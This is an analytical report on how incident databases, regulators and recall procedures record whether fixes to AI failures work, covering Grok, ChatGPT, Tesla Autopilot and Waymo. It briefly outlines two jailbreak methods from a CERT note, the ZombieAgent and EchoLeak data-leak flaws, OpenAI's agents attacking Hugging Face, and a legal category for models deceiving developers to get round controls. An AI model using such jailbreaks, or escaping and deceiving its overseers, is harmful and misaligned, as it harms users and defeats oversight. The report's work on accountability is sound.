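To show that a repair failed, a public record must show that the developer knew about a failure and changed something in response, and that the same failure then happened again. Existing records often show what the developer knew, but they seldom describe the repair and almost never include a later test of it.

### The AI Incident Database

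The AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive that opened to the public in 2020, was created to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes two models for it. One is aviation, where airlines and investigators share records of accidents and near-accidents, a practice that has helped reduce deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. The other is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number that everyone can use to refer to it. McGregor argued that once people list and share bad outcomes, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms".

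In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document, usually a news article, and an incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. When a new article, lawsuit or regulator's finding concerns an event already in the database, editors add it to the existing incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes this matching as manual and uses a copy of the data with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. Incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, but that isn't an exact total because editors sometimes merge duplicates.

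The database's nearest equivalent to a recurrence is a "variant", an incident that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the term because one model can produce thousands of similar failures, more than editors could investigate separately.

The definition doesn't mention repairs, so the number of variants doesn't show how many fixes failed. Suppose the household chatbot gives three people the poisonous recipe in March, the developer announces a fix in April, and a fourth person gets the recipe in June. Editors could file all four cases under one incident, although only the June case is a recurrence. If a new model had produced the June answer for a different reason, editors might open a separate incident, and someone counting variants would miss the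 regression.

Failed repairs can also stay out of the database because nobody was hurt. Under the current rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually not an incident, and neither is a security demonstration that harmed no one. If a researcher retests the chatbot and gets the recipe but doesn't mix it, the result is good evidence that the repair failed, but it isn't a reportable incident. At most, it could enter as an "issue", the database's category for harm that has not yet occurred.

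Editors of the AI Incident Database can attach a company's response to an incident, such as an updated model, but their notes on later developments are optional. Companies can also submit their own accounts of what went wrong and how they will prevent it from happening again. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* describes two responses, one about a security robot that collided with a toddler and one about fake accounts on Facebook, and finds that both lacked detail on prevention. A company may have acted even if the incident record contains no response.

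### Records compiled by software

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that gathers its material automatically. A news service groups articles that seem to cover the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the highest incident number in the AI Incident Database.

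Some of the difference in size comes from double counting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it can split one incident into several entries when coverage continues for months. This makes recurrences hard to count, because a late article about an old failure and an article about its return can both appear as new entries for the same product.

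The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort existing reports from the AI Incident Database under five classification schemes. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Better sorting makes trends easier to see, but it can't supply facts about a repair if the original reports left them out.

Some entries do describe a failed fix, such as the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions*. But that entry's searchable categories include things like industry, type of harm and who was affected, and none covers the status of the fix. A researcher who wanted to find every failed fix in the monitor would have to guess the words used in each summary.

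### An unsupported claim of theft

Automatic summaries can also get the facts wrong. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* correctly dates OpenAI's second fix to December 2025, but adds that "incidents of data theft had already occurred". The monitor labels this text as AI-generated.

Radware's researchers extracted data to demonstrate the flaw, not to steal from a user. The OECD entry names no victim, thief or date, and its explanation refers only to an article about the vulnerability. The language model probably misclassified the demonstration as a theft. Thefts remain possible, but the entry gives no evidence of any.

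*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which was compiled by people, handled a similar case more carefully. It catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents and recorded whether each involved harm to a real party or only a demonstration. It lists EchoLeak, a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer, although the title of a paper on EchoLeak calls it a "real-world" exploit. Of the 199 disclosures that came from researchers or companies reporting a flaw responsibly, only two involved documented harm. ZombieAgent also came to light this way, so a claim of actual theft needs better evidence than the OECD entry offers.

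The distinction matters in judging OpenAI's first repair. The incomplete fix left people's private data exposed, but the data was stolen only if someone used the remaining gap.

### One note on two jailbreaks

A vulnerability record documents a flaw, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of security flaws to the affected companies and publishes notes about them. Its note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers two techniques that worked on several companies' models with almost identical wording.

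The first, called Inception, asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then another inside it, where the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. The second asks the model how it should *not* answer a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. The center rated both as low severity on their own, but warned that an attacker could use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing or malicious software.

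The note appeared on 25 April 2025. It gives the date on which the center notified each company.

| Company | Notified (2025) | Days before publication | Status for Inception | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None received |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None received |
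| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None received |

The note also names Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks, but it has no entry for Microsoft.

The note describes the repair in one sentence, which states that various vendors have provided statements and "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the note, in which only DeepSeek made a statement, and that statement mentions no specific change. DeepSeek argued that the model had invented the supposed internal settings in the report, classed the problem as a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. The note records DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although its description lists DeepSeek among the affected services.

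The note is good evidence of when seven companies were told about the jailbreaks, which could matter if one later claimed ignorance. It is poor evidence of repair because it doesn't identify which companies changed their services, when or what they changed, and it gives no test results. The center last revised it four days after publication. Someone who got Inception to work on ChatGPT a year later could use the note to argue that OpenAI knew about the technique, but not to show that a repair had failed.

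### Why nobody has a count of repeats

Researchers have used these databases to count types of harm and types of response, but they have not published a count of failures that returned after a fix. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a review of the field, describes incident analysis as in its early stages and cites large studies of recurring categories of harm. A category of harm can recur even if no developer's repair has failed. For example, voice-cloning scams may appear in the news every week, each involving a different tool.

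The agent registry comes closest to the necessary data. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. To find duplicates, they compared identifiers, sources, dates and titles, and a person reviewed each proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records. This procedure stops several reports of one event from inflating the total, but it doesn't identify separate events in which the same failure recurred.

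The registry has a field for remediation, but for 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources don't describe how the safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate how well any safeguard works. They also note that people seldom report safeguards that hold. A successful repair may go unreported, so even a complete list of failed repairs wouldn't show what share of repairs fail.

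What enters a database depends heavily on who is looking. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main analysis, and none of the 75 involved harm to a real party. Leaving them out raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes a cluster of incidents from Kosovo among the 148 added to the AI Incident Database between May and July. The cluster came from a search through older local news, and Atherton warns against reading it as a measure of how often harm occurred there. Counts of recurrences would have the same bias. Grok's failed fix is well documented because journalists retested it, but a less famous product could fail just as often without anyone checking.

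News coverage of an AI failure also tends to stop before a repair has had time to fail. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified organisations' responses to AI failures using 9,705 news articles from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and a third archive. It used only one article per incident from each archive, which keeps famous cases from dominating the results but leaves out later articles that might have reported whether the response worked.

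Even an accurate count of incidents can mislead without figures on use. If the household chatbot gives the dangerous recipe to four people in the month before a fix and four in the month after, but twice as many people ask about cleaners in the second month, the failure rate has halved even though the count is unchanged. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and found that use was growing much faster. It calls the incident index very noisy because it mixes actual harms with blocked attempts at misuse and allegations in lawsuits. The comparison covers the whole industry, so it can't show whether any particular repair held.

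Searching by product name doesn't solve the problem either. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, point out that a widely used model accumulates incidents from many unrelated applications, while a relevant precedent may involve a different model. They describe software that matches incidents by what people were using the system for. This software could warn a company about other companies' failures before it launches a product. To establish a recurrence, a researcher would still need to know which version failed each time.

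Developers have much of the missing information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they can collect comprehensive data on their own incidents, but outsiders can't analyse records that stay inside the company. Public archives rely on media coverage and voluntary submissions and have little technical input, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Compulsory reports to regulators could narrow this gap, but only if they cover what happened after the fix.

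### Proposals for better flaw reports

Better reports from the people who find flaws could improve these records. Longpre and colleagues found the existing reporting channels confusing and poorly connected. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, they built an open-source reporting form called FLARE-AI. Existing forms have between 7 and 53 fields, while FLARE-AI requires six answers and allows up to 30. Its later questions depend on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately.

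The form produces a standard report that software can read and that the person who found the flaw can send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. For a flaw like Inception, this would replace a separate submission to every company. A shared coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can also follow up with the recipients, but that role has limits. In the case of VU#667211, the center notified seven companies and published a statement from one.

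Longpre and colleagues also call for a safe harbour, which, like Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, would legally protect good-faith testers. People submitting a report to FLARE-AI first indicate whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does, FLARE-AI directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

Wider reporting carries risks, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers and someone could abuse the system that distributes reports. FLARE-AI reduces the first risk by not keeping reports on its own servers. It therefore has no history of a flaw, so somebody else would have to connect, for example, a report from March with a recurrence in September.

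Too many reports could also overwhelm the people who read them. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues proposed in 2022 to group variants so that editors would not have to process every event separately. An easier form may bring in more duplicates and trivial complaints. Standard fields should help recipients sort them, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI speeds up sorting or repairs.

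People will also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define it as any behaviour that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They acknowledge that any such definition involves a judgement about how AI ought to behave. DeepSeek's reply to the CERT Coordination Center shows that a company can accept that a technique works and still deny that it is a vulnerability. A broad definition seems better at the reporting stage, provided the record includes the developer's objection, because a narrow one would let a company keep a failure off the record by arguing that it isn't a flaw.

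### What a record would need to contain

The table lists the information that would let an outsider establish a failed repair, and what VU#667211 provides.

| Field | What it would establish | In VU#667211 |
|---|---|---|
| Date each developer received the report | When the developer had notice | Yes, for seven companies |
| Exact product, version and settings | Which system failed | Product names only |
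| Date of the repair, what changed and which products it covered | What the developer claimed to have fixed | One undated sentence |
| Trials and failures before and after the repair, and who ran them | Whether the repair worked at first | No |
| Results of later tests, with dates and versions | Whether the repair lasted | No |
| Whether the repair was still running when the failure returned | Whether something got past it or a later change removed it | No |
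| Link to the earlier failure, with reasons for treating the two as one class | Whether this was a recurrence | No |
| Evidence of harm, kept apart from demonstrations | What the failure cost people | Possible harms only |

None of this requires publishing a working jailbreak. A coordinator could keep the exact prompts private and publish only the dates, versions and results.

A record for the household chatbot might show that the developer received the report on 3 March and put a classifier on both the website and the kitchen speaker the next day. On 5 March an outside tester tried 300 different prompts from the failure class and got no dangerous answers. On 10 September, after a new release, the same tester tried 300 new prompts of the same kinds and got nine dangerous answers, with the classifier still running. If the failure rate had been the same in both tests, there would be only about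 a 1 in 500 chance of all nine occurring in the later one. An outsider could conclude that the protection had probably weakened since March, and the developer would know to check the new release first.

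## What laws and regulators require once a failure is known

Regulators can demand much of the information missing from public records, including dates, causes and details of the repair. Most of the rules that applied to AI in early December 2026 require a developer to report a failure or act on it, but don't define a successful repair. The main exception is a European ban on AI tools that digitally undress people, which took effect on 2 December.

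### Whether the developer must report the failure

The EU's AI Act has two reporting systems. One covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the European market. Article 55 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires their developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign are still bound by the Act, but must show that they comply in some other way.

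The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets reporting deadlines that run from when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report goes to the EU's AI Office and must describe the harm and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

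The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Officials could use this analysis to find out whether an earlier repair had failed. But the code doesn't define "resolved" or require the developer to retest the repair later. It also lets a developer add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. This could help link a recurrence to the original failure, but it could also make a series of failures look like one event. Outsiders can't check which has happened because the reports are confidential.

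These deadlines depend on harm, so a known failure can exist for months without triggering one. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If it was, the first report was due by 25 July, five days after OpenAI discovered the attack. Radware's demonstrations that ChatGPT could leak emails probably required no report, since there is no evidence that anyone stole a user's data.

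The AI Act's other reporting system covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 73 generally requires a report within 15 days, shortened to ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

Sources disagree about whether the Article 73 reporting duty is already in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* dates it from 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The dates differ because the EU's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but did not change the date for Article 73. Read literally, the law has required reporting since August 2026, but a duty on high-risk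 systems is hard to enforce before the rules that define those systems apply.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

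- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

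Few of the failures in Grok, ChatGPT or Fable 5 would qualify. Even the escape of OpenAI's agents would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes, because they injured nobody. An incident report has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it doesn't have to describe a repair.

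New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Congress could also override both state laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some state AI laws.

The federal government has not created a comparable duty. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Participation is voluntary, and the program covers flaws in ordinary software that AI may help find, so a chatbot's developer has no duty to report a jailbreak to it. The order also disclaims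 any intent to create mandatory licensing for new models, although ten days later the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the most capable models | 2 to 15 days | Voluntary, but the underlying duty is law |
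| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US clearinghouse | Nothing | None | Voluntary |

If a researcher found that the household chatbot recommended a poisonous mixture, its developer probably wouldn't have to report this under any of these rules. If a user followed the advice and ended up in hospital, a developer that had signed the EU code would have 15 days to report it, provided the chatbot ran on one of its most capable models. A cleaning-advice system is unlikely to count as high-risk, and one poisoning is far below California's threshold for a catastrophe.

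### Whether the developer must correct it

The AI Act will require correction as well as reporting for high-risk systems. Under Article 20, in the European Commission's current text, a developer that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The developer doesn't have to be certain, so a credible outside report could trigger the duty. The developer must also inform distributors and the organisations using the system. The Future of Life Institute's page on Article 20 lists two starting dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, which match those Latvijas Banka gives for incident reports.

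Article 20 of the EU AI Act sets no separate test for a repair. The system has to comply with the Act again, but the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. A developer could block the reported input and argue that the system was now robust enough. An official who disagreed would have no fixed failure rate to cite.

Article 73 also requires the developer to investigate a serious incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. The developer must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in any way that could affect later study of the causes. This need not delay an urgent repair, because the developer doesn't need their permission. It could save a copy of the model, instructions and filters, notify the authorities and install a patch on the same day.

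For general-purpose models, officials decide case by case. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request further safeguards under Article 93. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

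The code of practice says only in general terms what safeguards should achieve. They must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaking, and a developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office.

The code is more specific about later changes. Developers give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. If a planned change to a model would materially undermine the case that its risks are acceptable, the developer must complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the change. This is close to compulsory regression testing, but it covers only systemic risks. An update that made the household chatbot recommend the poisonous mixture again would probably not require a new assessment.

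Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These requirements give the evaluators they admit much of the legal protection that researchers have sought, and would help an outside organisation keep its regression tests hidden.

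### The European ban on nudification tools

The amending law of July 2026 bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers general tools such as an image generator if their safeguards are inadequate. For a general tool, an official has to answer three questions:

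1. Is the forbidden material a foreseeable and reproducible result that people can obtain without significant technical modification?
2. Does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it, taking foreseeable misuse into account?
3. Do those safeguards also correct misuse that the developer has observed or that others have reported?

A system breaks the ban if the answer to the first question is yes and either of the other answers is no. The law's preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them in the same way, explains what "adequate" means. Safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. They should also account for known misuse and foreseeable ways around them. If somebody reports a way around them, the developer should take adequate corrective measures, as far as is reasonable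 for that system.

This test covers much of what an engineer would look for. A developer has to demonstrate the effect of its fix, so a promise isn't enough. Nor is blocking one reported prompt if obvious rewordings still work. Because the test refers to the state of the art, officials can also compare a developer's safeguards with those of its competitors. In January, Reuters reporters found that Grok sexualised their photographs while three rival systems refused. That kind of comparison could show that a safeguard was falling short.

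The test still doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. The binding text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts a sufficient reduction. Suppose a filter misses one forbidden request in a thousand. Out of a million such requests, it would let through about 1,000 images. A company could call this a sufficient reduction, but the people in those images could reasonably say that the filter had not reliably protected them.

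The ban also doesn't cover all the images behind the scandal that led to it. It covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes partly nude images that show neither. Many of the Grok images that caused the outcry showed women in bikinis or other revealing clothes. X could therefore comply with the ban and still let people make some of these images, though other laws may forbid them.

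Under the preamble, officials judging what correction is reasonable for a model with public weights should consider how the developer released it. Publishing the weights may therefore reduce what a developer has to do after a failure becomes known.

The preamble also states that the ban should not prevent red-teaming for child sexual abuse material to check compliance where national law provides a defence. Testers still have to rely on that defence, so the ban doesn't make such tests legal everywhere in the EU.

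The AI Office enforces the ban for AI systems built into very large platforms such as X, and for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can make a company's promised repairs binding, and can reopen the case if the company breaks those commitments or supplied incomplete information. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. If X's January promise about Grok had been a binding commitment, officials could have penalised X for any part it failed to keep.

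EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, because the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its prohibitions. The criticism has some force because much now depends on undefined terms. But the ban still contains a clearer test for judging a repair than the older parts of the Act do.

### Liability for a product left unrepaired

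The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, expressly including software, but doesn't order anyone to repair them. National laws based on it will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

Under the older rules, a company could often escape liability by proving that the defect did not exist when it first sold the product. The revised directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The developer of the household chatbot could therefore be liable if an update caused the dangerous advice, or if it learned of the advice and never released a fix.

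The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer will find it very hard to use this defence for a failure already reported to it.

The test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can apply this test to the repaired product, but it sets no numerical threshold. It is also stricter than asking whether the developer acted reasonably. A developer might test its repair thoroughly, miss one unusual wording and still have to compensate the person who typed it. But a product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so a company doesn't admit a defect just by releasing an improvement.

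### Whether the model itself must change

Most of these rules let the developer choose the repair, so a filter is acceptable if it works well enough. Three other bodies of law come closer to requiring a change to the model.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, set the most direct requirements. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to act promptly, for example by stopping the output and removing the content. The provider must also report the matter to the authorities and make corrections through measures "such as" further training of the model, wording that doesn't clearly forbid other kinds of repair.

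China's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final version. It required providers to filter unacceptable content and, within three months, to use training or similar means to prevent the model from generating it again. A regulator applying the draft could have checked whether the failure had returned. The final version dropped the deadline and the duty to prevent a recurrence, so a provider can comply by taking corrective measures, and a recurrence doesn't by itself prove a violation.

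This change makes the rule weaker but more realistic. Developers cannot guarantee that further training will remove a behaviour permanently, and a strict duty to prevent every recurrence might have led them to block whole subjects. But China could have kept a deadline for retraining and testing without requiring a perfect result.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered some companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photographs from deactivated accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, imposed a similar requirement for data its app had collected from children.

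Those orders dealt with data the companies should not have used, so deleting the model removed the benefit of the violation. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a known failure. The agency alleged that the chain's facial-recognition system had for years wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using such technology for security and required it to delete the images and the models built from them. If it later uses similar systems, it must test them and stop using them if it can't control the risks to customers.

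The Rite Aid order includes both a condition for continued use and a duty to delete. But it binds only one company, and deletion is a blunt remedy for a general-purpose model. Deleting the household chatbot's model because of one bad answer would also remove its correct safety warnings, and a replacement trained on the same data might make the same mistake.

Another question under European data-protection law is whether blocking a false statement counts as correcting it. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

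A second complaint, in 2025, concerned a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. OpenAI had since added web search to ChatGPT, which no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model, where OpenAI would still be processing it even if users could not see it.

What data-protection law requires depends partly on whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores statistical relationships between tokens, not records about people. On that view, the right to correction applies to what the product says, and reliably blocking the incorrect output could be enough. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that some models do contain personal data and that authorities must decide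 case by case, considering how likely it is that someone could extract the data. It also said that authorities could order a company to delete a model it had developed unlawfully.

Noyb's argument is strongest when a model has memorised a false statement from its training data. The unlearning experiments showed that hidden knowledge can come back after further training, so a filter might block the statement today but fail to protect the person after the next release. The argument is weaker when a model generates a false story about a crime by combining a real name with a common kind of news story. There may be no stored sentence to erase, and it may be better to train the model to respond that it has no information about the person. In either case, testing the product with many questions about that person would be more useful evidence than a company's statement that it had deleted something.

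### How a regulator's letter creates notice

A regulator can also change a developer's legal position without passing a rule or opening a case. In December 2025, dozens of US state and territorial attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection and other state laws, wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The attorneys general warned about chatbots' "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, linked them to serious harm, including deaths, and said that inadequate safeguards might break state law.

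The letter asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to testing models for these outputs before release, letting independent experts evaluate the models and publish their findings without the company's approval, and publishing timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs. It also asked them to notify users who had been exposed to potentially harmful outputs, much as companies notify customers after a data breach.

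None of these demands was binding in itself, because attorneys general can enforce the law but can't create new duties by letter. But the letter did fix a date by which each company knew of the problem. If one of these chatbots later encouraged a user's delusions, its developer could hardly claim that it hadn't been warned. A prosecutor could also ask what the company had done since receiving the letter, and treat a failure to reply as evidence that it had ignored the warning.

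Because the letter described a broad class of failures, it gave notice of more than a user's report about one conversation would. This breadth also gives companies a defence, because they can argue that they knew chatbots sometimes flatter people without knowing that a particular model had a specific defect. A letter that included test prompts, the affected versions and the observed failure rates would make that argument harder to sustain.

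The letter also gave notice only of the failures it described. xAI received it about two weeks before Grok's surge of sexualised images, but its warnings about sycophancy and delusions had little to do with photo editing. News reports from May 2025 are much better evidence of what xAI knew about the image failure.

The attorneys general's demands mostly concern procedures. A company could publish a response timeline, run tests and notify users while its chatbot went on reinforcing delusions at the same rate. They did not set a maximum rate or say how a company should prove that a repair had worked, but they asked for independent evaluations that companies could not suppress, which would at least let outsiders check.

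## Recalls of driving software, where a regulator tests the remedy

American regulators already have a procedure for checking whether a software repair worked in cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, can reopen a recall when a failure seems to have returned. It did this with Tesla's Autopilot in 2024 and with Waymo's driverless taxis in November 2026. The taxis had kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.

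### From investigation to recall query

1. NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, often after complaints, crash reports or news stories. If its concerns remain, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, with more testing and a closer study of crashes.
2. The manufacturer files a recall, in which it describes the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy.
3. The manufacturer carries out the remedy. For a software defect, this usually means sending an update to the cars over the internet.
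4. If the failure continues, NHTSA can open a recall query, which asks whether the remedy was adequate. The query can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall.

Section 30120 of title 49 of the US Code requires a manufacturer to remedy a safety defect free of charge. If the manufacturer chooses to repair a vehicle and doesn't do so "adequately" within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price, less depreciation. If the vehicle isn't adequately repaired within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, that counts as evidence of unreasonable delay unless the manufacturer can rebut it. The government can also hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has reasonably met its duties, and must order specific action if it finds that the manufacturer has not.

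The section doesn't define an adequate repair or set an acceptable failure rate, so it is no more exact than most AI laws. Its advantage is that it leaves that judgment to an agency that can demand evidence. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo that a company that doesn't answer such a request fully and on time risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series.

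### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot was adequate to fix safety threat* reports that NHTSA studied roughly 1,000 crashes over two years and found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) records that the agency began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. Tesla filed a recall for about 2 million cars on 12 December and wrote that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

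The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's view that poor driver monitoring had led to the crashes, but agreed to add the warnings, according to Electrek (2024).

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation because of the recall and opened a recall query at the same time. It gave three main reasons for doubting the remedy:

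- At least 20 crashes had involved cars that already had the update.
- Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.
- In NHTSA's own tests with the cabin camera covered, the warnings to the driver began no differently after the update than before. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes this result.

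The crashes are the weakest evidence. With 2 million cars on the road, some would crash even after a good repair, and the count means little without the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update. The camera test is much better evidence because it compares the two versions under the same conditions. But it covers only one condition, and the update may have done more for drivers whose camera was working.

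Tesla's argument about driver misuse also has limited force here, because the recall was supposed to make misuse less likely. A driver who ignores the road is at fault, and that matters when a jury divides the blame for a crash, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*. But if drivers misuse the system just as often after the update, their fault doesn't show that the update worked.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts the cars that received the repair and doesn't measure whether the new warnings had any effect on drivers. The documents that opened the query raise serious doubts about the remedy but contain no finding that it failed.

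### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo explains in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its cars began to break this rule because of a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how they predict what other road users will do. The cars try not to block "priority vehicles", which include buses. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could decide that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

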